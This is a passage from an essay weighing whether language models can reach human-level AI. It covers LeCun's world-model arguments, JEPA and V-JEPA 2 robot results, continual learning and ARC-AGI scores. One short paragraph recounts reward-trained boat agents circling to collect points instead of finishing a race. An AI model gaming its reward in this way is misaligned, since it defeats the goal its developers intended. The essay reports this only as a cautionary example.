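They also point out that taking the most common of several answers raised one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points. This is weaker evidence against LeCun than they suggest. Even under his formula, the right answer would be the most common if 37% of answers were right and the wrong ones all differed.

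A better reply is that models can correct their errors, which LeCun's formula leaves out. If a model and its tools catch and repair 90% of errors, the effective error rate per token falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a 100-token answer is right 90% of the time. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reviews evidence that models correct errors much less reliably without an outside check, such as a test suite or a proof checker. It also suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder for them to fix.

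Dependence between errors can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which errors left in the text raise the failure rate of later steps. The rate at step *t* is about *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1), where *q* is the initial rate and *c* is the strength of the effect. With *q* = 1% and *c* = 0.02, the failure rate reaches 7% by the hundredth step. Nobody has fitted the model to data, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the effect looks real. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), models predicted an answer's last digit more accurately when they were given the correct earlier digits than when they relied on their own.

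Still, the prediction that compounding errors doom language models has not held up. In METR's May 2026 tests, one model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take skilled people about three hours. If such a task takes 50,000 tokens, LeCun's formula would require an error rate of about one in 220,000 tokens. It is much more plausible that most errors are harmless or that the model repairs them. Researchers who still worry about compounding errors tend to treat them as an engineering problem. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), for example, restates the worry almost unchanged and then proposes a training method that corrects faulty segments.

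### What a child sees

LeCun's second argument is that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by eye as a large language model is trained on. A model might train on 30 trillion words, which at five bytes a word is about 1.5 × 10^14 bytes. A person would need half a million years to read it all. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for about 16,000 hours by age four, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has seen about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

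The Decoder's report on a debate in which LeCun made this argument gives the rate as 20 megabytes a second and the total as 10^14 bytes. These figures are inconsistent, because 20 megabytes a second would give about 10^15 bytes. The comparison holds either way, since the higher rate would only mean that the child takes in more data.

LeCun infers that text is too narrow a source. A child learns within months that objects fall and that they keep existing when out of sight, and much of this is too obvious for anyone to write down. He was still making the comparison in July 2026, at a Paris conference that Dina (2026) covered in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

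But the number of bytes in data is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it. Most of the visual stream is redundant because each moment is nearly identical to the last, whereas people write text to pass on what they have found out. Children born blind also develop ordinary intelligence, although they still learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement.

LeCun's own research makes the byte count look even less important. In *V-JEPA 2*, a project he took part in at Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times the waking life of a four-year-old, yet the model can do far less than a four-year-old. Something other than the volume of visual data must explain most of the child's advantage. It could be what evolution has built in, the child's freedom to act on things and see what happens, or a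 better way of learning. LeCun would stress the last, but he would need a separate argument for it.

The argument is more convincing as a case for training on video as well as text. In slides for an April talk, LeCun (2022) estimated that a system predicting video frames gets millions of bits of feedback from each sample, while one learning by trial and error gets a few bits from some samples. Someone could accept all of this and still keep current training methods, just adding more video.

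### Predicting a messy world

In his third argument, LeCun explains why he thinks that wouldn't work. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, typically around 100,000 tokens. The possible next frames of a video are far too numerous to list. Even for a small colour image, 256 pixels square with 256 levels for each of three colours, there are about 10^473,000 possibilities. "You can't really represent a distribution over all possible things that may happen," LeCun said in the debate.

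A network could instead produce a single best guess for each pixel, but the resulting image would be blurry. If a ball might roll left or right, the image with the lowest average error has a faint ball on both sides. The network would also waste computation on details that nobody could predict. Assran and colleagues give the example of the exact position of every blade of grass in a field.

The best reply is that a system can draw from a distribution without listing every possible outcome. Many modern video generators start with random noise and refine it in steps into one plausible clip, and different noise gives a different clip. The Decoder reports LeCun as saying that attempts to apply text-style prediction to pixels have failed for 20 years. That is out of date if he means that nobody can generate realistic video, but he may well be right if he means that realistic video doesn't guarantee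 an understanding of cause and effect, and that generating it to choose an action takes a lot of computation. He hasn't softened his view. He called pixel prediction a false problem in his September 2026 talk at the computer-vision conference ECCV, according to the headline of 雷峰网's report, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

### Learning to drive

The fourth argument is that people learn faster than machines. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies have spent years and enormous amounts of data on self-driving cars. LeCun (2022) opens *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the position paper that set out his programme, with the question of how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals. His answer is that the teenager already has a world model, and so can predict, without trying it, what would happen if they drove off a cliff.

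This is a good argument for learning how the world works before learning a particular skill, but pretraining serves the same purpose. By 16, a person has been awake for almost 90,000 hours, so driving lessons add a little training to a great deal of general experience. Language models can also learn a new task from a few examples after very expensive pretraining. The disagreement is over whether that pretraining gives them the kind of knowledge that physical skills need.

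LeCun has some evidence for this. At Davos in January 2026, he noted that AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code, yet "we don't have domestic robots" or level-five cars, which can drive themselves anywhere and in any conditions (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen. A missing world model is only one possible cause of this gap. Cars also have to meet a far stricter safety standard than chatbots, and robot hands are difficult to build.

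### The debate with Adam Brown

Around the time he was leaving Meta, LeCun defended these arguments in public against Adam Brown, a physicist and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder, Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, where a simple rule (leave more offspring) produced great complexity given enough time. Brown pointed out that language models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and that researchers had found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

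LeCun agreed that the models had superhuman knowledge in text form, but he said they didn't understand physical reality. He observed that no robot could clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher. He also thought the models were too poor at planning to pose an existential threat.

The two were partly addressing different questions, since a model could prove theorems and still break the plates. Brown's evidence does count against one of LeCun's claims, that next-token prediction is itself the fundamental flaw. If training on such a simple objective can produce mathematical ability that nobody designed, the objective's simplicity is a poor guide to what a network can learn from it. A network might even learn a model of the physical world, and researchers have tested this by examining the internals of language models. Brown's expectation of further progress has also held up well in mathematics.

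### How JEPA works

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a complete agent with six modules, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans* summarises the design. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts future states. A cost module measures how undesirable a state is, which LeCun calls "discomfort", and an actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory keeps track of states, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. All six are differentiable, which means a program can calculate how a small change in any module's input would change its output and pass that information back to earlier modules.

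The joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is LeCun's proposal for how the world model should learn. In the video version, training starts with a clip, *y*, and a copy of it, *x*, with some parts removed. An encoder, *E*, turns the incomplete copy into a representation, which is a large set of numbers that summarises it. A second encoder, *E*′, does the same for the full clip. A predictor, *P*, receives the first representation and a marker, *m*, showing which parts are missing, and tries to predict what the second encoder produced for those parts. Training reduces the difference between the two:

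loss = |P(E(x), m) − E′(y)|

Because the predictor does not have to reproduce pixels, the encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves, and keep predictable ones, such as the path of a ball.

This freedom also allows the system to reach zero loss without learning anything useful. If both encoders gave the same constant output for every clip, the predictor would always be right, but the representation would contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. A system that predicts pixels can't fail in this way, because the data determine its target.

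There are several ways to prevent this. One pushes the representations of unrelated inputs apart. Another, VICReg, forces each number in the representation to vary across inputs and discourages duplication among the numbers. Assran and colleagues made the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first and did not let training adjust it directly to suit the predictor.

Balestriero and LeCun introduced a simpler fix in *LeJEPA* (2025). It pushes the distribution of representations across many inputs towards a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. A constant output has no spread, so it can't match this distribution. A network with 1.8 billion parameters trained smoothly with this method. A network a third of that size reached 78.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with only a simple linear classifier applied to its representations.

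### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

V-JEPA 2 is the fullest published test of these ideas on a real machine. Its encoder has about a billion parameters and was trained on 22 million videos and images. Scale helped here too, so LeCun evidently objects only to scaling the wrong design. Across six recognition tests, the average score rose by 1.0 point with more data, 1.5 points with a larger model and 0.8 points with longer training.

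V-JEPA 2 was good at predicting what people would do. In a test on kitchen videos, it predicted the cook's next action one second in advance. The right action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. The previous best system, which used a language model and had eight billion parameters, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it predicted further ahead.

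Planning also requires knowing what one's own actions will do. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. The recordings included failures, and the researchers used no labels for the task or success. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC.

To use it, a person supplies a photograph of the goal. The encoder converts the photograph and the camera's current view into representations. A search program then draws 800 random actions, and the predictor estimates the representation each would produce. The program scores every action by how close its predicted result is to the goal, then draws a new batch resembling the best ones. After ten rounds it sends one action to the arm, the camera takes a new picture, and the search begins again. Choosing each action takes 16 seconds.

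Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and ran each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations without predicting results.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
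| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With only 20 trials per task, a score of 80% is compatible with a true success rate between about 56% and 94%. But the advantage over Octo in handling cups is too large to attribute to chance.

In one laboratory, the researchers also tested Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, although it considered only a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2-AC. It failed every pick-and-place trial, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of those trials with the cup and 50% with the box. A pick-and-place task takes up to 18 actions, so planning one can take about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos.

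This is the most direct evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting every detail is wasteful, but the researchers were comparing their own system with Cosmos, which, as far as they knew, nobody had used to control a robot before. Cosmos also works with compressed video instead of raw pixels, so the difference between the two systems is more a matter of degree than LeCun's argument implies.

The system needed a lot of human help. The researchers tried camera positions by hand until one worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, with the object in the gripper and then near its destination, and the system moved from one photograph to the next on a fixed schedule. In effect, the researchers did the configurator's job from the 2022 design by making the plan, and left the system to work out the movements.

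Assran and colleagues give two reasons why longer plans are difficult. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially, so even ten options at each step allow 10^18 sequences over 18 steps. Errors also accumulate when the predictor works from its own earlier predictions. LeCun makes the same criticism of language models, and it applies to his own design as well. V-JEPA 2-AC limits these errors by observing the scene again after every action, much as a coding agent does by running its tests.

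### What the theorems prove

A representation can be good for prediction and still jumble the facts that a planner needs to keep apart. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, worked out conditions under which this can't happen. They suppose that the world has *N* hidden variables, *z*, such as the positions of objects, and that some unknown process turns these into images. The encoder sees only the images. For their main result, they assume that the variables are independent of one another, that each has a Gaussian distribution that stays the same over time, and that they change from one moment to the next like this:

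z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how closely one moment resembles the next, and η is fresh Gaussian noise. LeJEPA trains representations to change as little as possible between the two moments while keeping a standard Gaussian distribution overall.

Klindt and colleagues proved that the best possible solution recovers the true variables exactly, except for a rotation or reflection. This is because a linear function of *z* has a correlation of ρ with its own value a moment later, while the quadratic part of a function has a correlation of only ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any distortion of the true variables therefore makes the representation change more than necessary, so training removes the distortion.

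They also proved three other results. In a broader class of worlds, where variables are independent, distributions don't change and noise is additive, the Gaussian is the only distribution that gives this guarantee. If training comes close to the best solution, the representation comes close to the true variables. Planning with the rotated variables gives the same plan as planning with the true ones, as long as rotation doesn't affect the costs. They checked the proofs in Lean, taking some standard results as given.

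The assumptions are much narrower than the paper's title suggests. The state of a door that is either open or shut doesn't follow a Gaussian distribution, and the position of a cup isn't independent of the hand that holds it. In one of the paper's own experiments, on a simulated arm with two joints, the representation captured 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the arm's positions were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, but never more than 50% when they came from recordings of an arm pursuing goals. Much of the data a useful robot records would also come from pursuing goals. The main theorem also covers only the state of the world, whereas a planner has to learn the effects of actions as well.

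Even when the theorem applies, the leftover rotation is a practical problem. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup left without disturbing a knife. If one number in the robot's representation mixes the positions of both objects, a correction meant for the cup could also shift the knife. No statistical test on the representations alone can detect the mixing, because a standard Gaussian has the same distribution after any rotation.

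Their method, which builds on LeJEPA, instead uses how the images depend on each number. It picks the rotation in which each number affects as few parts of the image as possible. They proved that this recovers each hidden variable separately, though not the variables' order or signs, as long as no two variables affect exactly the same set of observations and their effects don't cancel out. The method can be applied to an already trained model.

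Zheng and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, but raw video could easily violate it. If an object could appear anywhere in the frame, its horizontal and vertical positions would affect the same pixels. The method worked well in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but they used only simulated or rendered data and leave a trial on a physical robot to future work.

### AMI Labs and LeCun's record

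LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). That is a lot for a new company, but it would pay for only about two of today's frontier training runs. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, a co-author of V-JEPA 2 who now leads the company's work on world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story. The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships.

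Writing for the French technology site Numerama, Cadot (2026) describes a study that LeCun and Balestriero posted on 29 October. They say that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If so, this is further evidence that size alone isn't decisive. Most people who are optimistic about current techniques would agree with that.

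LeCun's record as a forecaster is mixed. His 2023 claim that language models were doomed by compounding errors has proved wrong in practice. His claim that they would not lead to household robots has held so far, although language models have started to control robots in tests.

At Davos, LeCun said he couldn't imagine building agentic systems that can't predict the consequences of their actions, and in April he said that almost no existing agents could do so. Yet agents built on language models now complete software tasks that take people hours. Either such work doesn't require a world model, or language models have learned something that serves as one. LeCun could answer that an agent working on software can undo most mistakes and try again, unlike a robot that drops a tray of glasses.

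LeCun's central prediction, that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, remains open and is becoming harder to test. At Davos he ruled out reaching it "by training LLMs or by training on text only", but frontier developers already train on images and use reinforcement learning, and they may add parts of his approach. If a language model with a JEPA-style video module reached AGI, LeCun and his critics would both claim to have been right.

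LeCun is also cautious about his own approach. At Brown University he said that, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence, without having reached it. The forecast runs to 2031 and will be hard to score, because it depends on what researchers believe rather than what a machine can do.

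## The case that the missing part is the ability to learn

Some researchers think today's models mainly lack a good way of learning, whatever the subject. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and the 30 trillion words in LeCun's comparison are about 300,000 times as many. A language model trained on that much text knows more than any person, but it stops gaining lasting skills once its developer freezes its parameters. These researchers want a machine that can learn a new job from a little experience and keep what it has learned, but they disagree about what to add.

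### How much practice a machine needs

Ilya Sutskever has unusual standing to criticise scaling because he did as much as anyone to start it. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular, and later co-founded OpenAI. He now says the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025, and Transformer quotes him as saying it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

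Sutskever's reason, which he gave Patel in a November 2025 interview, is that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. This would explain why a model can excel in tests and still make elementary mistakes at work. The recent successes in mathematics are consistent with his view, since mathematics is one of the fields in which developers train models most heavily.

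Sutskever hasn't said what he would add. He told Patel that he had ideas but couldn't discuss them freely, so outsiders can assess only his account of what is missing.

LeCun makes a similar point with the example of a teenager learning to drive. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A person driving 13,000 miles a year would need about 15,000 years to cover 200 million miles. That figure overstates how much practice the system needed, because it drove many of those miles after it was good enough to carry passengers. But even a small fraction of them would be far more practice than a teenager gets.

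Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that people might just be better than models at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world", thanks to biases that evolution built in, rather than better learners in general. In that case, some of a model's training makes up for what a newborn is born with, and a developer might need to do that part of the training only once.

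### Learning without human examples

Richard Sutton and David Silver think machines should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that human data is running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They want agents to learn continuously for months or years, rather than in short, separate conversations. The reward would come from measurable results instead of a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's sleep and heart rate.

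Silver was Sutton's doctoral student and led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning from 2013 to 2026. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach without imitating human data. His model for it is AlphaZero, which beat the chess program Stockfish without studying human games. AlphaZero's chess skills wouldn't help it fold a protein, but Silver is betting that the learning method will carry over to other problems. Transformer reports that the company has no product and probably won't for a long time.

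AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and a clear result at the end of every game, two advantages that most jobs don't offer, so it could play tens of millions of games against itself. If one trial of a business decision takes a day, ten million trials take 27,000 years, or 27 years with a thousand copies in parallel. Silver and Sutton therefore need either good simulators or a method that learns from far fewer trials. Pretraining on human text is the usual way around this problem, but Silver wants to do without it.

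An agent that learned only from reward could also be more dangerous than one pretrained on human writing. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents controlling boats in a racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. Marblestone argues that models pretrained on human writing pick up roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust. He thinks the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising these models first. If Silver succeeds in building an agent that learns only from reward, developers will need some other way to give it acceptable aims.

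### Why a frozen model learns little on the job

Suppose a company uses a model as a bookkeeper and corrects fifty of its mistakes in the first month. A human bookkeeper would turn those corrections into habits, but the model's parameters would not have changed by the end of the month.

A developer could train the model on the corrections, but the same parameters support many different skills, and training on a narrow set of examples tends to damage the others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In pretraining, developers avoid this by mixing all kinds of text together. Experience at work comes in sequence and covers a narrow range of subjects, such as bookkeeping. Developers can mix old examples back in, but this makes training more expensive, and fifty corrections are still very few to learn from.

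Separate learning for each customer also creates practical problems. A developer serves many customers from one set of parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, every private copy takes up a terabyte. Low-rank adaptation, a widely used technique, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 parameters, an addition of rank 16 has 2 × 10,000 × 16 = 320,000 numbers, instead of 100 million. That solves the storage problem, but the developer still has to decide which experiences should change the model. And once the parameters change, the model in use is slightly different from the one the developer tested for safety.

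Developers therefore rely on substitutes. A long context lets a model use everything that has happened during a task, including rules it has just worked out, but the context has a maximum length and its contents are lost when the task ends. Written notes last longer and work well for facts and explicit rules (this client pays in euros), but they work badly for skills that people can't put into words, such as a sense of when an account looks wrong. The model also has to find the right note at the right moment. Retraining produces lasting skill, but it happens when the developer releases a new version, and that version serves all customers.

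Patel still thinks this limits what models are worth. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". A model can write a proof without knowing the customer, but a video editor gets better by working with the same person for months and learning tastes that person may never have described.

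### What the ARC puzzles measure

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, if two programs play chess equally well but one has played a hundred games and the other forty million, the first is more intelligent.

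The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, accordingly says a system would be AGI if it could learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as people do. This differs from the economic definition because a model that had practised every job in advance could do most economically valuable work and still fail Chollet's test.

The foundation's tests, the ARC-AGI series, are meant to measure learning while relying as little as possible on knowledge. In a version 1 puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the "before" grid into the "after" grid (every enclosed area turns yellow, say). The test-taker then gets a new "before" grid and must produce its "after" grid exactly. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Two people who took the private version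 1 test scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest.

For years, Chollet's main evidence against scaling came from version 1. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, hardly more than much smaller models. In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he wrote that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". He was right about pretraining by itself, and he credited later progress to test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its approach, and sometimes its parameters, while working on a problem.

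Version 2, introduced in 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules. Two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The foundation's 100% score for people therefore describes what a group can do, and a typical person might miss a fair number of the puzzles.

Version 3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal, and no points along the way. They have to experiment, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions they take compared with a human baseline. The foundation set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public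 and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

### Scores and costs up to late 2026

When version 3 appeared, frontier models scored below 1% (0.26% according to ARC Prize (2026), 0.51% according to Zeng and colleagues). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The table gives selected scores, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*. The lower version 3 scores for the autumn models come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

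| Model | Date | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3, standard | Version 3, fuller memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | early 2025 | about 10% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | – | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | – | – | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
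| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The last two columns differ mainly in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra also ran at different levels of reasoning effort, maximum in the standard harness and high in the other. At maximum effort in the other harness, it scored 98.6%.

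Fuller memory raised the score more than extra reasoning effort did. With GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", fuller memory raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Raising the effort to its maximum in the standard harness only brought it to 62.7%. OpenAI had noticed the memory problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

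The foundation reports both results because it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone. But a human player also remembers why they made the last move, so the fuller-memory score is arguably the fairer comparison. With fuller memory, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledges that this didn't happen.

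Getting models to learn new tasks is still expensive. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per version 2 puzzle. A more elaborate system built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, and the winner of that year's contest scored 24% at about $0.20. On version 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a run that cost $18,817. Human testers earned about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they completed it, so the same money would have paid them to complete over a thousand games, far more than the test contains.

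Much cheaper systems are catching up. Entrants in the foundation's annual contest must run their systems offline on limited hardware, and the winning score on version 2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the version 3 public leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours. Its agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The system was not trained on the test games. When a system learns a small game, written memory can therefore do much of what might have seemed to require changing its parameters.

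Other entrants do change the parameters. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on the puzzles alone, with no internet text. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by late 2026 a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low compared with those of frontier models, but the networks had very little data to learn from. Transformers may need less data than their usual training suggests.

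The version 3 results refute the simple claim that a frozen model can't learn anything unfamiliar, but they only partly address Sutton's and Sutskever's complaints. The benchmark scores each game separately, so a model gets no credit for playing its fiftieth game better than its first. It also counts only the actions taken inside a game, whereas Chollet's definition takes account of everything a system experienced beforehand. For a frontier model, that includes trillions of words and perhaps many similar games. *ARC Prize 2025* had already found that models reason well mainly where their training covered the relevant knowledge.

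The games are also small and predictable. Weeks after the models' first near-perfect scores, Patel still said that a key difference between people and AI is how quickly people master new video games. That no longer holds for games like those in ARC-AGI-3, though it may hold for a long commercial game. GPT-5.6 has beaten Pokémon FireRed, but players have been writing guides to that game for over twenty years. The foundation says Astra's results are not proof of AGI. It plans to launch version 4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

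### Adding rules and symbols

Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable at applying rules, and he wants to combine them with symbolic, rule-based systems. That proposal looks better than his forecasts about language models, which have been mixed. He told Leah Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that the models had reached a "point of diminishing returns", which is hard to reconcile with what they have done in 2026.

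In one set-up that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra was given a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find routes, then one with rules for combat and one for the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Even without code, it kept track of games in a compact notation of its own. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many failures in open-ended work.

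Marcus was arguably right about the need for symbols. But OpenAI didn't have to design a symbolic module for mazes, because a general-purpose model wrote the symbols when it needed them. That fits Sutton's bitter lesson at least as well as it fits Marcus's account.

People can also push a model in this direction. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far and plan inside it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, whose parameters stayed the same, it scored about 99% on the public version 3 games. The harness made a very large difference, although the score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. GPT-5.6 was tested on hidden games, and Zeng and colleagues also used a stronger model to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better result.

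Symbolic programs can solve some puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for the simplest set of rules that fits a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public version 2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53%. The winning score was 24.03%, though perhaps on different puzzles. The result supports Marcus's view that symbolic and neural methods complement each other, but large language models with code had far higher scores by then.

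Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, makes the stronger claim that language models alone can't produce truly new ideas. He compares a model to a net that always has small holes, no matter how tightly you weave it. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines a language model with an explicit network of concepts that can change after training. The company says its system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet built like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's reporter and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced a similar and apparently passable design, so this example doesn't show that the added network was necessary.

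Chollet's research would depart further from current techniques than any of these hybrids. He wants to find the shortest symbolic program that explains the data. To do this, he would replace gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of parameters that trains neural networks, with a method he calls symbolic descent. This could in principle need much less data. According to Summify's summary of an interview, the approach has perhaps a 10–15% chance of success.

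### Extension or new paradigm

Optimists can reply that most of these additions extend current techniques. Genewein and colleagues class continual learning as an evolution of the current paradigm rather than a shift to a new one. They also think developers may get around a shortage of text by training models on data from the models' own interactions, in simulation and in the real world. This is close to what Silver and Sutton proposed, except that it starts with a pretrained model.

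They chose the label because of the amount of work already under way on continual learning, but that shows where the effort is going, not how different the solution will be. It may be more useful to ask whether a developer could keep the model it already has. It could if it relied on notes, longer contexts, code or regular retraining. Silver's learner and Chollet's symbolic descent would require a new model, because both start again with a different kind of training. A developer could probably keep its model and update the parameters daily if somebody found a reliable way to prevent forgetting, which could take either a series of small improvements or a new idea.

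Demis Hassabis's estimate of a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are missing is consistent with both. It also implies less delay than it may seem to. The transformer appeared in 2017 and the first reasoning models in 2024. If ideas of that size arrive about every seven years, one more would come in the early 2030s and a second around 2040. Two examples are a poor basis for a forecast, and the wait could be shorter because the field now has far more researchers and computation than in 2017. OpenAI, which has as much invested in language models as anyone, has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to look for new architectures.

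## The case that society, not capability, sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the choice between these research programmes matters less than it seems to. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy, because people and organisations change slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They reject the label of sceptic, and say their expectations about AI's effect on work are at the aggressive end of the range among economists who study it.

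### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's development into methods and products, and its spread into early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage.

| Stage | Example | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making a capability reliable and convenient to use |
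| Early adoption | People creating simple apps with AI | Learning what the product is good for |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising work, changing laws, getting many parties to agree |

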